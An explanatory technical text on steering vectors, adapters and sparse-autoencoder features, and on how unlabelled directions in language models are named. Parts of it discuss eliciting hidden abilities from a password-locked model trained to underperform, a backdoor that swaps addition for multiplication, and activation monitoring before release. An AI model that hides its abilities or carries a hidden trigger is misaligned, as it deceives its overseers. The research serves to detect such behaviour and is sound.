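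A deliberately locked model is a better test of finding hidden abilities. Other researchers had trained DeepSeek-Math-7B to imitate a much weaker model's answers unless the prompt contained a password. On MATH, a set of competition problems, it scored 3% without the password and 65% with it. Mack learned 512 exponential vectors from 8 questions, kept the one that did best on 32 other questions, and tested it on 100 more. Accuracy rose to 23%, so the vector recovered 20 of the 62 points that the lock had removed.

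With 100 test questions, the true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from about 15% to 32%, but even 15% is far above 3%. As with the arithmetic vectors, the objective contained no answers, but Mack used the answers to 32 validation questions to choose the vector. The experiment therefore shows that at least one of the 512 vectors was useful, but not that someone without an answer key would have found it. The vector also recovered less than a third of the lost performance, so failing to elicit an ability this way is weak evidence that a model lacks it.

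Mack also tried a larger model, Qwen1.5-32B-Chat, with the same ten-layer span and calibration target, even though it has 64 layers. One of the vectors made the model interpret requests in terms of music theory. Asked about identity theft, the model described it as playing the melody of one song over the chords of another. Mack picked this example by hand, but the label "music theory" does predict the vector's effect on a request unrelated to music.

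There is less evidence that each output direction captures a specific effect. If it did, removing it from the target layer's activations should suppress that effect. For the one behaviour Mack tested, removing a single output direction mostly failed to suppress it, while removing an average of many worked better. He suggests that the individual directions may capture side effects further downstream. An output direction is therefore an extra clue about what its paired steering vector does, but not yet a reliable description.

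### Letting the push depend on the input

A steering vector adds the same numbers at every token, and learning many vectors doesn't change this. Some behaviours may need different changes at different tokens. For example, a model that swaps addition for multiplication at one step of a calculation has to act differently at that step than everywhere else.

*Mechanistically Eliciting Latent Behaviors in Language Models* therefore also tries adapters. An adapter is a small trainable change to a model's weights, and the usual kind is LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation. Mack and Turner attach one to the multilayer perceptron (MLP) at the source layer, the part of a layer that processes each token separately. If m is the list of numbers inside the MLP at some token and W is its matrix of output weights, the MLP normally adds Wm to the residual stream. With the adapter it adds

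Wm + R·B(Aᵀm)

The matrices A and B each have only r columns, where r is the rank. The columns of B are fixed directions, and Aᵀm determines how much of each direction a given token receives. Mack and Turner train A and B with the same objective they use for vectors.

A rank-1 adapter adds a single direction b, with strength equal to the dot product of m and a column a. Suppose m is (100, 2) at one token and (101, −3) at another. If a = (0, 1), the strengths are 2 and −3, so the adapter pushes the two tokens in opposite directions. If a = (1, 0), the strengths are 100 and 101, so the adapter is almost exactly a steering vector. Real models have a few directions in which activations are very large and nearly constant, so an adapter can easily end up adding nearly the same vector at every token.

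This seems to happen often when researchers train adapters on chosen examples. In *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025) studied models that act on the implications of facts scattered through their fine-tuning data. They found that in many cases the adapter essentially adds one constant steering vector that pushes the model towards a general concept.

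A constant vector doesn't always account for the whole effect of training. In *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them* (2026), adapters trained from different random starts moved the activations in almost the same direction, with cosine similarities of 0.97 to 0.98 in three models. Adding this direction to the untrained model at one layer shifted its choices towards the belief in question, but the largest shifts were only 30% to 60% of those from training. The rest of the effect may depend on the input, or it may come from changes that training made elsewhere in the network, which adding a vector at one layer may not reproduce.

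Mack and Turner's main example of an unsupervised adapter comes from Qwen-1.8B-Base. They trained it on one arithmetic problem without a worked example, and the model began to reason in Portuguese. The model also answered other problems of the same kind in Portuguese, but it got the arithmetic wrong in a different way each time. It explained a times b as a sum in one case and as (a + b)(a − b) in another, and all four published answers are wrong. "Portuguese" therefore describes the adapter well, but the post's name for it, "Portuguese mathematical reasoning", overstates what it does.

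The adapter's one consistent effect doesn't seem to require an adapter, since the replication on Llama found fixed vectors with similar effects for Vietnamese, Chinese and German. Adapters also didn't help with the subtle backdoor that swapped addition for multiplication, where a push that depends on the input should have had an advantage. Mack and Turner had the impression that adapters generalise less well than vectors, which they attribute to the extra freedom that lets an adapter fit the details of a single training prompt. They suggest that using more prompts or limiting how many tokens the adapter may change could help, but leave this to later work.

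### Turning twenty adapters back into vectors

An independent researcher has since tried to combine the advantages of both methods by searching with adapters and then reducing each one to a vector. The researcher trained 20 rank-2 adapters, each acting on all 48 layers of a 14-billion-parameter Qwen1.5 chat model.

The objective was to change the model's output rather than the activations at a target layer. It rewarded a large Kullback–Leibler divergence between the next-token probabilities with and without the adapter. On its own, this reward led to gibberish, because a model can move far from its usual output by spreading probability over every token. The researcher therefore added a term that favours confident predictions. Training took one pass through 384 prompts, which described situations such as drunken friends talking at three in the morning or people commenting anonymously online.

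To reduce an adapter to a vector, the researcher ran the model with and without it on the same prompts and averaged the difference in activations at each layer:

v = (1/N) Σ (h_adapted(x) − h_original(x))

The vector v is a difference of means between two versions of a model rather than two groups of texts. It requires no labels because we know which version produced each activation. It is the constant vector closest to the adapter's actual shifts in squared distance, for the same reason that the difference of means is the best constant shift for contrast pairs. However, it discards whatever varies from input to input. If an adapter shifts the activation for one text by (3, 1) and for another by (3, −1), v is (3, 0).

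The researcher then checked how much of each adapter's behaviour its vector preserved. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash compared the adapted model's answers to 96 prompts with the original answers and wrote six short summaries of the differences. It did the same for the model steered with the vector. The researcher matched the two sets one to one, choosing the pairs that were most similar in meaning overall, and averaged their similarities. The scores ranged from about 0.71 to 0.86.

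The researcher counted the top five vectors, a quarter of the total, as linear and interpretable. Three had clear names. One made the model ask follow-up questions, one made it preachy and one made it more empathetic. The researcher checked the first name by counting question marks and the other two by having Gemini compare the steered answers with the original model's in blind tests. These checks supported the names at moderate strengths. When a vector was scaled beyond about four times its original length, the text deteriorated and the advantage over the original model disappeared.

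The other two are less convincing. Gemini described one as adding a third character to the conversation, but reversing its sign reliably produced alliterative, poetic text, which would be hard to predict from that description. The other made the model mention being an AI more often, but the researcher says it didn't generalise well. A stricter count would be three out of 20.

The similarity score is also hard to interpret. One adapter made the model rude almost everywhere, and its vector failed to reproduce the rudeness but still scored 0.80, near the middle of the range. Summaries of two unrelated behaviours would probably be somewhat similar too, so the scores should be compared with that baseline. The researcher averaged the activations over both the training and test prompts, so the vectors weren't entirely independent of the test.

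The rude adapter's effect was easy to recognise and name, but its average shift didn't produce it. A search restricted to constant vectors might therefore have missed this behaviour. The study doesn't show whether the rudeness depended on the input or on how the adapter's changes in different layers interacted.

### More coverage and more to inspect

The evidence that a larger search finds a wider range of behaviours is mostly informal. Mack's impression is that the compressed Jacobian misses interesting vectors that the exponential version finds, such as the one for music theory. The compressed Jacobian uses 32 random combinations, so it can't produce more than 32 meaningful directions. But more vectors don't necessarily mean more behaviours. Mack says that with at least ten prompts the algorithm is good at finding many vectors for the most salient concept in the data. That gives plenty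 of candidates to someone who wants that concept, but someone looking for unexpected behaviours may find that most of the 512 vectors are near-repeats, and still has to pick out a rare behaviour among them.

Checking the vectors now takes longer than finding them. Scoring 512 vectors on 32 questions requires 16,384 answers from the steered model, and Mack reports that running the model had become the bottleneck. Without an answer key, someone has to read the outputs. At one minute per vector, that would take more than eight hours, compared with about 30 seconds for training.

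Adapters pose a different problem, because each one combines many directions. Each adapter in the 20-adapter study can write along at least 96 directions, two in each layer, and a separate set of weights for each direction determines how strongly it acts on a given token. A description therefore has to cover when the adapter acts as well as what it does. A vector is easier to study, because a researcher can vary its strength, reverse its sign and observe the results.

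Some uses of learned directions don't require naming them all in advance. *Mechanistically Eliciting Latent Behaviors in Language Models* proposes training a large set of vectors or adapters before a model's release, then monitoring the model's activations for anything that resembles one of them. Auditors would have to investigate a vector or adapter closely only after a match. In reply to a commenter, Mack agreed that someone still needed to show that such monitoring works.

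## How well do sparse autoencoder features work as steering vectors?

A sparse autoencoder can learn millions of directions, far more than deep causal transcoding does. It also gives each direction a strength on every token of ordinary text, so researchers can see where a direction is active before they steer with it. Anthropic reported in 2024 that these directions can steer a large commercial model, but simpler methods did better on a benchmark published in 2025. Much of the debate since then has been about how to choose the right directions from the many that an autoencoder learns.

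### The encoder, the decoder and the loss

A sparse autoencoder is a small network that researchers train on a language model's activations, usually at a single layer. Its encoder turns an activation h into a list of feature strengths, and its decoder turns those strengths back into an approximation of h:

fᵢ(h) = max(0, wᵢ·h + bᵢ)

ĥ = c + Σ fᵢ(h) dᵢ

Here wᵢ holds the encoder's weights for feature i, bᵢ is a number, c is a fixed vector, and dᵢ is the feature's direction, a column of the decoder's weight matrix. A dictionary usually has many more features than an activation has numbers, so unlike principal components, its directions can't all be at right angles to each other.

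With that many features, the network could copy activations almost perfectly by using all of them at once, and nobody would learn much from the result. Training therefore has to discourage it from using many features together. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, minimise the average of

‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σ fᵢ(h) ‖dᵢ‖

The first term is the reconstruction error, and the second penalises the total strength of the active features. Without the factor ‖dᵢ‖, the network could reduce the penalty by making the strengths tiny and the directions very long. Gemma Scope, a public set of autoencoders for Google's Gemma 2 models, was trained with a penalty on the number of active features instead, and sets a strength to zero unless it passes a learned threshold.

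Suppose activations have two numbers and the dictionary has three features, with directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). Let c be zero and λ be 0.5. The first two features can rebuild the activation (3, 4) exactly, with strengths 3 and 4, for a loss of 0.5 × 7 = 3.5. The third feature alone can also rebuild it exactly, with strength 5, for a loss of 2.5. The loss is lowest, at about 2.44, when the third feature has strength 4.75 and the approximation is (2.85, 3.8). The penalty therefore makes the loss lower with one feature than with two, but it also makes the reconstruction slightly too short.

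An encoder can produce these strengths. For the third feature, the weights (0.6, 0.8) and b = −0.25 give 5 − 0.25 = 4.75. The first feature has to stay off, but weights equal to its direction, (1, 0), would give it a strength of 3. The weights (1, −0.75) give 3 − 3 = 0, which keeps the feature off without changing its direction.

To steer with the third feature, a researcher raises its strength in the decoder's sum. Raising it by 2 adds 2 × (0.6, 0.8) = (1.2, 1.6) and leaves the rest of the sum unchanged. This is the steering equation h′ = h + αv, with v equal to the decoder column and α = 2. Researchers often then add back the reconstruction error h − ĥ, so that steering doesn't also remove the part of h that the autoencoder failed to capture.

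Another option is to clamp the feature, which means setting its strength to a fixed value k on every token:

h′ = h + (k − fᵢ(h)) dᵢ

With k = 10, the activation (3, 4) moves by 5.25 along the third direction, to (6.15, 8.2). If the feature is off, the activation moves by the full 10. Every token is therefore pushed in the same direction, but by an amount that depends on how active the feature already is.

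The encoder's weights would make a worse steering vector than the decoder's. In the example, the −0.75 in the first feature's weights only keeps that feature off when the third one is active. Adding (1, −0.75) to an activation would needlessly lower its second number. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) use decoder columns in *Steering LLMs?* because weights that detect a signal well can differ from the signal itself.

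As with PCA, nothing in the loss depends on later layers, so adding a decoder column may have no useful effect.

Templeton and colleagues trained three autoencoders on the middle layer of Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet, with about 1, 4 and 34 million features. On average, fewer than 300 features were active on a token, and the reconstructions explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations. About 65% of the features in the largest autoencoder were never active in a sample of ten million tokens. One of the others was active on references to the Golden Gate Bridge. Many features responded to the same concept in several languages and in images, although the autoencoders were trained only on text.

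They also found that changing a feature's strength could change Claude's behaviour in line with the feature's description. But for their closest checks they deliberately picked features that were easy to interpret, so we can't tell from these examples how often a random feature from the dictionary would steer well.

### Choosing a feature

Training a dictionary needs no labels, but choosing a feature from it often takes descriptions or labelled texts. The descriptions often come from Neuronpedia, a public website, where language models wrote them from the texts that activate each feature. A researcher can also compare two sets of prompts. *Look Before You Steer* (2026) scores each feature by the share of task-related prompts on which it is active minus the share of neutral prompts on which it is active, and keeps the 300 features with the highest scores. A feature active on 60% of task prompts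 and 5% of neutral ones scores 0.55. This method requires knowing which prompts belong to the task, and a researcher who knows that could compute a difference of means instead.

### AxBench

The most influential test of these features as steering vectors is *AxBench* (2025), by Wu, Arora and colleagues. It covers 500 concepts and two layers in each of two models, the 2-billion and 9-billion-parameter versions of Gemma 2. The concepts are descriptions of Gemma Scope features, so every concept has a feature that is supposed to match it.

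In the detection test, AUC measures how well each method's scores separate texts that contain a concept from texts that don't. In the steering test, the model answers ordinary instructions while the researcher steers it towards an unrelated concept. Another language model then gives each answer separate ratings of 0, 1 or 2 for including the concept, following the instruction and fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give 3 / (½ + ½ + 1) = 1.5. A zero on any rating makes the overall score zero, so a vector gets no credit for adding the concept if it makes the text unreadable.

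The table gives detection scores averaged over both models and all layers, and steering scores for the 9-billion-parameter model. For prompting, another model writes an instruction to include the concept. The LoRA adapter is trained on examples of the concept.

| Method | Detection | Steering, layer 20 | Steering, layer 31 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.93 | 1.08 | 1.07 |
| LoRA | not tested | 0.60 | 0.58 |
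| Difference of means | 0.94 | 0.32 | 0.16 |
| Autoencoder feature, chosen by description | 0.70 | 0.19 | 0.14 |
| Autoencoder feature, chosen with labelled texts | 0.92 | 0.19 | 0.14 |
| First principal component | 0.65 | 0.13 | 0.10 |

Prompting steered the models far better than any other method tested. It is a demanding baseline, because developers train these models to follow instructions, but it is also what most people would try first. The autoencoder features did worse than the difference of means, though only by 0.02 at layer 31, where the difference of means also did badly. So the features' poor performance is due only partly to the autoencoders, and partly to the method of adding a fixed vector.

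The two autoencoder rows differ only in how the feature was chosen. Picking the feature that best separated labelled texts raised the detection score from 0.70 to 0.92, which suggests that many of the published descriptions were inaccurate. But it didn't improve steering, so a feature can be excellent at detecting a concept and still be of little use for producing it.

### Features that detect and features that produce

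Arad and colleagues offer an explanation, illustrated earlier by the "primary" and "hair" features. They call a feature an input feature if it mainly reflects the tokens in the model's input, and an output feature if it mainly raises the probability of certain next tokens. They measure both roles with a list of 20 tokens for each feature. They get this list using the logit lens, which treats the feature's direction as if it were the model's final activation and shows which tokens it favours.

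The input score is the share of the feature's most strongly activating tokens that appear on this list. For the output score, they give the model the neutral prompt "In my experience," and strengthen the feature a great deal. They then look at the highest-ranked token from the list and compute

(1 − r/V) p

where r is the token's rank among all tokens, V is the size of the vocabulary and p is the token's probability. For a token near the top of the ranking, the score is roughly its probability. (In full, the score subtracts the same quantity without steering, but on a neutral prompt that is close to zero.) This takes one run of the model per feature and no labelled data.

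Arad and colleagues scored 100 random features from every layer of the two Gemma 2 models. In the first half of the layers, most features had high input scores and output scores near zero. In the last third, the pattern reversed. Few features scored high on both. This is plausible because early layers have to represent what the text contains and late layers have to determine the next token. Layer 20 of the larger model, one of the layers used in *AxBench*, is about halfway through the network, where most features still have output scores near zero.

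Discarding features with low output scores improved steering. A threshold of 0.01 removed about 60% of the features. Before filtering, a steered continuation of up to 20 tokens contained an average of between 0.5 and 0.6 tokens from the feature's list. With a threshold of 0.9, the average rose to between 1.1 and 1.4. Removing the same number of features at random made no clear difference. This test is nearly circular, though, because the output score and the measure of success use the same list of tokens.

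*AxBench* provides a more independent test, because a language model judges whether the answer contains the concept. Keeping only features with an output score of at least 0.1 raised the average score from 0.293 to 0.546 at layer 20 and from 0.387 to 0.470 at layer 31, improvements by factors of about 1.9 and 1.2. Arad and colleagues describe a two- to threefold improvement, but they compare their filtered features with the scores originally reported in *AxBench*, which were much lower than those of their own unfiltered features.

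When the filter removes a feature, it also removes that feature's concept from the average, so the filtered scores cover fewer concepts than the scores for LoRA and the difference of means, which cover all 500. The filtered scores therefore show that some features steer well and that a test that takes little compute can find them, but they don't help someone who wants to steer with one of the discarded concepts.

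*Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) ranks features by how strongly their activity correlates with a behaviour, and finds across several methods and tasks that the top-ranked features are not the best ones for steering. One concept may be split among several features, and the paper finds that features pointing in nearly the same direction as a trained classifier tend to steer about equally well. The ranking can therefore miss features that would steer just as well as the ones it selects.

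*Look Before You Steer* takes the 300 features that best distinguish task prompts from neutral ones and discards any that barely change the model's next-token probabilities. Some of the remaining features still failed to reach the steering target at any strength tested. In a model with 9 billion parameters, this happened for 2.7% of features at layer 20 and 46% at layer 36.

Arad and colleagues found the most promising features in late layers, which seems to conflict with that trend, but the two studies measure different things. A late feature may easily raise the probability of the tokens it promotes most without shifting the model far enough towards a broader target, and few layers remain to amplify its effect.

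### The 2026 reply

Jørgensen and Hansen argue that *AxBench* underestimated autoencoders because it relied on poor descriptions of the features. They start with human-written tags instead of the features' published descriptions. The tags come from posts on 11 Stack Exchange forums, on subjects such as cooking, law and sports, where users tag their own questions. A post about baseball might be tagged "baseball" and "mlb".

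For each post, they calculate the share of tokens on which a feature is active. The feature predicts a tag if this share is above a threshold, which they choose separately for each combination of feature and tag. They then score how well the predictions match the tags, using a version of the F1 score, which is high only if the feature finds most of the tagged posts and raises few false alarms. If a feature finds a fraction t of the posts with a tag and raises false alarms on a fraction u of the others, its score is

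2t / (2t + u(1 − π)/π + (1 − t))

The constant π is an assumed frequency for the tag, which makes scores comparable between common and rare tags. Jørgensen and Hansen set it to 0.001, so false alarms lower the score sharply. A feature with t = 0.6 scores 0.46 if its false alarm rate on the other posts is 0.1%, and only 0.10 if the rate is 1%.

They discard tags that appear on fewer than about 50 posts and features with an output score below 0.001, then keep the 50 best feature-tag pairs for each forum. They clamp each feature and choose the best of 20 strengths, using cross-validation to keep the answers used for choosing the strength separate from those used for scoring it. They say that *AxBench* used one strength for all features, but this conflicts with *AxBench*'s own description, so choosing a strength for each feature may explain less of the improvement than they suggest.

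On several forums, features chosen in this way steered the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model about as well as LoRA had in *AxBench*, where LoRA scored 0.60 and 0.58. This was true both at layer 32, which Jørgensen and Hansen used to tune their method, and at layer 17, which they didn't. Steering was still worse than prompting overall, but the gap had mostly closed on the rating for the concept alone. This suggests that the tags describe the features' effects well, and that steering still falls short mostly because it damages the rest of the answer.

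Some of their examples show this damage. When steered with a "China" feature, the model answered a question about places to visit in Montgomery, Alabama with a guide to Beijing, which scored zero because it ignored the instruction. An "alcohol" feature did better. When asked how to say "good evening" in French, the model correctly answered "Bonsoir" and then advised the user to drink responsibly.

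The judge also made mistakes. It gave no points for the concept when an "ornithology" feature made the model describe Walt Disney as a bird who grew up among finches and sparrows, or when a "Spain" feature made the model write a code comment in Spanish. The second case is less clearly a mistake, because although "Spain" is a reasonable description of the feature, someone who knew only that name might not expect Spanish comments in a program. Such errors probably make all the scores too low, though not necessarily by the same amount for every method.

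The comparison with LoRA is weaker than it looks because Jørgensen and Hansen took LoRA's scores from *AxBench*, which used different concepts. Prompting scored higher on their tags, which are simpler, than on the original descriptions, so LoRA might have as well. They also chose the tags because the dictionary had good features for them. Their results show that many features can steer towards a concept people recognise, but *AxBench* tested the harder task of finding a feature for a concept given in advance.

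The earlier result holds for features chosen by their published descriptions. Jørgensen and Hansen confirmed it by testing 100 random features with their Neuronpedia descriptions, which gave scores largely consistent with *AxBench*. But they refute the broader conclusion that autoencoders contain few directions worth steering with, at least in Gemma 2. They could not steer Llama 3.1 8B well with a different set of autoencoders. Their best results also depend on tagged posts, so the method that produced them is not fully unsupervised.

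One of their findings counts against a sharp division between features that detect a concept and features that produce it. Steering got only slightly worse when they left out the filter on output scores, even though the rest of their procedure measures detection. Features chosen by the procedure also steered better than random ones when both kept their original Neuronpedia descriptions. It may matter whether a feature detects a topic or a single word. A feature that is active on many tokens of a long post about baseball probably tracks the topic, and a model can also write about a topic. The "primary" feature, by contrast, tracked only a single word.

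A feature that both detects and produces a concept may still not be a component that the model uses. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compares ordinary autoencoders with versions that have some parts frozen at random values. The frozen versions scored almost as well on interpretability (0.87 against 0.90) and on detecting concepts with a few features (0.69 against 0.72). They scored slightly better on causal editing, which tests whether changing features changes the model's answers as intended (0.73 against 0.72). The paper also reports a test of four types of autoencoder on artificial data with known features. Three of them explained about 71% of the variance but recovered only 7% to 9% of the true features. Good steering is therefore evidence of what a direction does when added, but much weaker evidence that the autoencoder's training has found the model's own concepts.

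### Splitting a difference of means

General-purpose dictionaries have to cover everything in ordinary text, so their features may not match the contrast a researcher cares about. In *Disentangling Steering Vectors*, Hiramatsu, Atarashi and colleagues (2026) instead train a tiny autoencoder on the differences between two sets of texts. Their method, Steering Vector Dissection, is meant to find out what a difference of means is made of.

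A difference of means might need splitting because it can combine several concepts. Suppose half of the texts in one set differ from ordinary texts by (4, 0), because they discuss diseases, and the other half differ by (0, 2), because they mention research studies. The difference of means is (2, 1). Adding it pushes the model towards both diseases and research, even though no text in the set differs from ordinary texts in that direction. An autoencoder trained on the individual differences can keep (1, 0) and (0, 1) apart, because reconstructing each difference takes only one of them.

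The method has four steps:

1. Run the model on a positive and a negative set of prompts and responses, and record the activation at every token of each response. Pair each positive activation with the most similar negative one in the same batch, measured by cosine similarity, and subtract the negative from the positive.
2. Train an autoencoder with 16 features on these differences, with an average of four features active on each.
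3. Steer the model with each decoder column, and have a language model compare the answers with unsteered ones and describe what changed.
4. Discard columns that are unrelated to the positive set, that don't have the effect described, or that duplicate another column.

The method pairs the activations of individual tokens. A token's activation reflects both the token and its context, so subtracting the activation of a similar token should leave mainly the difference in context. Several positive activations can be paired with the same negative one.

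Unlike the usual kind, this autoencoder has no fixed vector c, and the researchers don't centre the differences before training it. Centring would subtract the average difference, which is roughly the vector they want to explain. So the autoencoder has to rebuild each difference as a sum of decoder columns with strengths of zero or more. If it does so accurately, the average difference is also a sum of these columns, each multiplied by its average strength.

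The average paired difference isn't exactly the difference of means, because the pairing can use some negative activations several times and others not at all. Hiramatsu and colleagues therefore check the difference of means separately, by scaling it to the typical length of the training differences and passing it through the autoencoder. The reconstruction has an average cosine similarity of 0.96 with the original and uses 9 to 14 of the 16 features, including all those that survive the filter.

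In their main experiment on a specialist subject, they sampled 8,192 prompts with responses from PubMedQA, a collection of biomedical research questions, as the positive set, and another 8,192 from Alpaca, a collection of general instructions, as the negative set. They tested two layers each of Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B. GPT-5.4 wrote the descriptions and made the final selection. To pass the filter, a column needed an average score above 1 out of 2 for how well its description matched its effect on 128 other instructions.

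At layer 20 of Qwen, four columns remained, described as "Cell-signaling and gene-regulation terminology", "Medical treatment and procedure jargon", framing the topic in terms of research studies, and clinical discussion of diseases. All four are present in the difference of means, but someone who had read only the dataset's name would have had no reason to separate them.

To measure how consistent each vector's effect is, Hiramatsu and colleagues steered the model on another 128 instructions and had a language model name the most prominent concept that steering added to each answer. They converted these names into text embeddings and averaged the cosine similarity over all pairs. A vector that always adds the same concept scores high. The table shows the results for PubMedQA, with the number of surviving vectors in brackets.

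| Model and layer | Difference of means | Autoencoder | Singular vectors | Random differences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, layer 13 | 0.185 | 0.331 (4) | 0.396 (4) | 0.209 (3) |
| Qwen, layer 20 | 0.205 | 0.329 (4) | 0.452 (3) | 0.187 (2) |
| Llama, layer 15 | 0.176 | 0.455 (2) | 0.554 (5) | 0.249 (1) |
| Llama, layer 23 | 0.143 | 0.406 (4) | 0.325 (1) | 0.389 (2) |

The autoencoder's columns were more consistent than the difference of means in every case. For the first signalling column in Qwen, the judge named "cell signaling pathway" eight times and mostly related terms the other times. For the difference of means at the same layer, it named "mouse model" four times and nearly every other concept only once.

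Some of the advantage comes from the filter, which keeps only vectors that have a consistent effect. The last column of the table gives results for 16 individual differences picked at random and put through the same filter, without the autoencoder. In three of the four cases, the surviving vectors were still more consistent than the difference of means. But only 8 random vectors survived in total, compared with 14 from the autoencoder, and the autoencoder's vectors had the higher average score in all four cases.

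The evidence that the autoencoder is needed is weaker. Hiramatsu and colleagues also took the top 16 singular vectors of the uncentred differences, which is PCA without the centring, and tried both signs of each. On PubMedQA, these scored higher than the autoencoder's columns in three of the four cases, though they had the advantage of 32 candidates instead of 16. Some were only loosely related to biomedicine, such as one for climate change and another for neural networks. Singular vectors have to be orthogonal, but that restriction did little harm to these scores.

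The measure also doesn't reliably distinguish a mixture of concepts from one broad concept. In one answer, the difference of means added "clinical and experimental studies of water safety engineering". This looks like one concept, biomedical research, applied to the instruction's subject. The judge included that subject in the name, so the names differ from one instruction to the next. A second measure avoids this problem by comparing the embeddings of whole answers with and without steering. On this measure too, the autoencoder's columns shifted the answers in a more consistent direction, on average, than the difference of means did, at all three steering strengths.

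A difference of means can also be narrow. In a second experiment, on unsafe and safe answers, the difference of means at layer 13 of Qwen scored 0.504, above the average of 0.438 for the seven surviving columns, because it was almost entirely about cyberattacks. Although the researchers had labelled the texts "unsafe", that word would have been a poor description of the vector, because the unsafe answers covered many other subjects.

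The number of concepts found in a vector also depends on dictionary size. For the same model, layer and dataset, dictionaries with 16, 32, 64 and 128 features gave 7, 8, 18 and 33 surviving columns, and the larger ones separated finer concepts. Repeating the PubMedQA experiment with a different random seed gave broadly similar subjects but kept 19 columns in total instead of 14. The four concepts found at layer 20 of Qwen are therefore one useful way of dividing up the difference of means, and a larger dictionary would probably have divided it further. Language models wrote and checked all the descriptions, and Hiramatsu and colleagues had no human labels to compare them with.

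## How is a direction given a meaning after it has been found?

Researchers name an unlabelled direction by reading the texts that activate it, checking which words it makes more likely, or comparing a model's answers with and without it. They can also split it into directions that already have names, or train a second model to describe it. One direction can get different names because some of these methods measure when it is active and others measure what it does.

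To compare methods for interpreting a direction, suppose a search without labels finds a vector v at layer 15 of a 30-layer model. Adding v makes the model present everything as bad news and deliver it gently. The researcher doesn't know this yet and has only the numbers in v.

### The texts that activate a direction

The most common technique is to run the model on a large collection of ordinary text, compute the projection h·v of each token's activation h onto the direction v, and read the passages where it is highest. For an autoencoder feature, the researcher uses the feature's strength instead of the projection. In automatic labelling, a language model reads the passages and writes the description.

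The twenty passages that activate v most strongly all come from university rejection letters, so the language model labels v "university rejection letters". Passages in which doctors explain test results also activate v, but too weakly to make the top twenty. Reading passages from further down the ranking would correct this label.

Reading the passages that most strongly activate a direction wouldn't help if ordinary text barely activates it, because those passages may have little in common. This may happen with a vector found by its effect on later layers. The passages also don't show what adding the direction does to the model. For example, the "primary" feature in Gemma 2 was easy to name but of little use for steering.

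### The words a direction promotes

Researchers can also name a direction using the logit lens, which Arad and colleagues used to list each feature's tokens. It multiplies v by the unembedding matrix W, which has one row for each token and normally turns the final activation into scores for the next token. The researcher then bases the name on the tokens with the highest scores. This requires no texts or training. For v, the top tokens might be "sorry", "sadly", "regret" and a few word fragments, and the researcher might choose the name "apology".

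The logit lens assumes that a direction means the same thing at layer 15 as at the last layer. This is roughly true in late layers but often false in earlier ones. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026) corrects for the difference with a Jacobian lens, which computes WJv, where J is the Jacobian from the given layer to the final one, covering the same token and later ones. J is averaged over a thousand prompts, unlike the Jacobians in power steering, so it reflects what a direction tends to make the model output across many contexts.

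Suppose each activation has two numbers, and W's row for "sorry" is (1, 0) and its row for "party" is (0, 1). If v is (0, 1), the logit lens gives "party". But if the later layers on average swap the two numbers, v reaches the last layer as (1, 0), and the Jacobian lens gives "sorry".

An older correction, the tuned lens, uses a matrix for each layer, trained to match the model's final output. Gurnee and colleagues found that it tends to show the model's eventual answer and miss the concepts the model uses before reaching it.

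All these lenses can name only single-token concepts. "Prompt injection" comes out as "prompt" and "injection", and the reader has to notice that they belong together. Even the Jacobian lens gives mostly noise in the first third of the layers, and its developers can't interpret some of its lists from later layers. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) gets around the single-token limit by deriving a direction from each candidate phrase and comparing it with the activation. However, it generates the candidates partly from the text that produced the activation, and a steering vector found by optimisation has no such text.

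An early comparison favoured the plain logit lens. In *Towards Unifying Interpretability and Control*, Bhalla, Srinivas and colleagues (2024) translated activations into named features, raised one feature above the rest, translated the result back and checked whether the model's text mentioned the concept. They used 210 open-ended prompts and four models, the largest with 8 billion parameters. For edits of the same size, the logit lens generally did better than the tuned lens, autoencoders and probes. Edits with any of these methods often made the text less coherent, however, and simple prompting did better still. The test suited the logit lens, because the concepts were simple and its features are already named after tokens. The autoencoders depended on published labels, and Bhalla and colleagues partly blame errors in those labels for the autoencoders' weaker results. Later work has weakened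 the ranking, since better labels and filters have improved steering with autoencoder features, and the Jacobian lens gives readable words at depths where the logit lens does not.

### Text steered in both directions

A researcher can also steer the model with αv and −αv on the same prompts and compare the answers. For example, when a user asks what time the library closes, the model might apologize that it closes at six when steered with αv, and say cheerfully that it is open until six when steered with −αv. From a few such pairs, a person or a language model could name the direction "breaks bad news gently". This name is more accurate than the earlier ones because it is based on how the direction changes the answers.

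The name given to a direction may be accurate only at the steering strength the researcher tried. In Steering Vector Dissection, for example, Hiramatsu and colleagues defined weak, intermediate and strong settings, each a multiple of the average activation length, but used only the intermediate one to write and check descriptions.

Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026), in *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, tested a wide range of strengths and found a label that was a very poor guide to the effect of steering. In Qwen3-1.7B, the texts that most activate one feature suggest the label "AI self-disclaimer", meaning a statement by the model that it is only an AI. When they asked the unsteered model about itself, 87.5% of its answers contained such a disclaimer. Adding the feature should have raised that share, but at the highest strength it fell to zero. At half that strength, the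 model spoke like a contemplative philosopher, although only a minority of these answers were fully coherent. In Gemma 2 2B, subtracting a similar feature removed the disclaimers, as its label would suggest, but it also made the model refer to itself as "we", in text that was coherent by every measure they used.

It isn't clear how common such switches are. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen screened 50 features in the Qwen model and found no other coherent case, because the text had already deteriorated at the strengths where its style changed. The usual checks for damaged text, which look for loops and unusual lengths, flagged nothing even at settings where the variety of words had fallen to a third of its normal level. A labelling model given such text could therefore describe the damage as the direction's meaning.

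### Why decomposition into features misleads

Mayne, Yang and Mahdi (2024), in *Can sparse autoencoders be used to decompose and interpret steering vectors?*, found two reasons why passing v through an autoencoder and reading off the names of the active features fails, even though an autoencoder may have a named feature for most concepts. They tested a difference of means for corrigibility, built from 340 contrast pairs at layer 14 of Gemma 2 2B, with a Gemma Scope autoencoder.

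The strongest feature in the result had a strength of 95.04. Passing in a vector of all zeros, which contains no information, gave the same strongest feature, with a strength of 89.06, and four of the same top five features.

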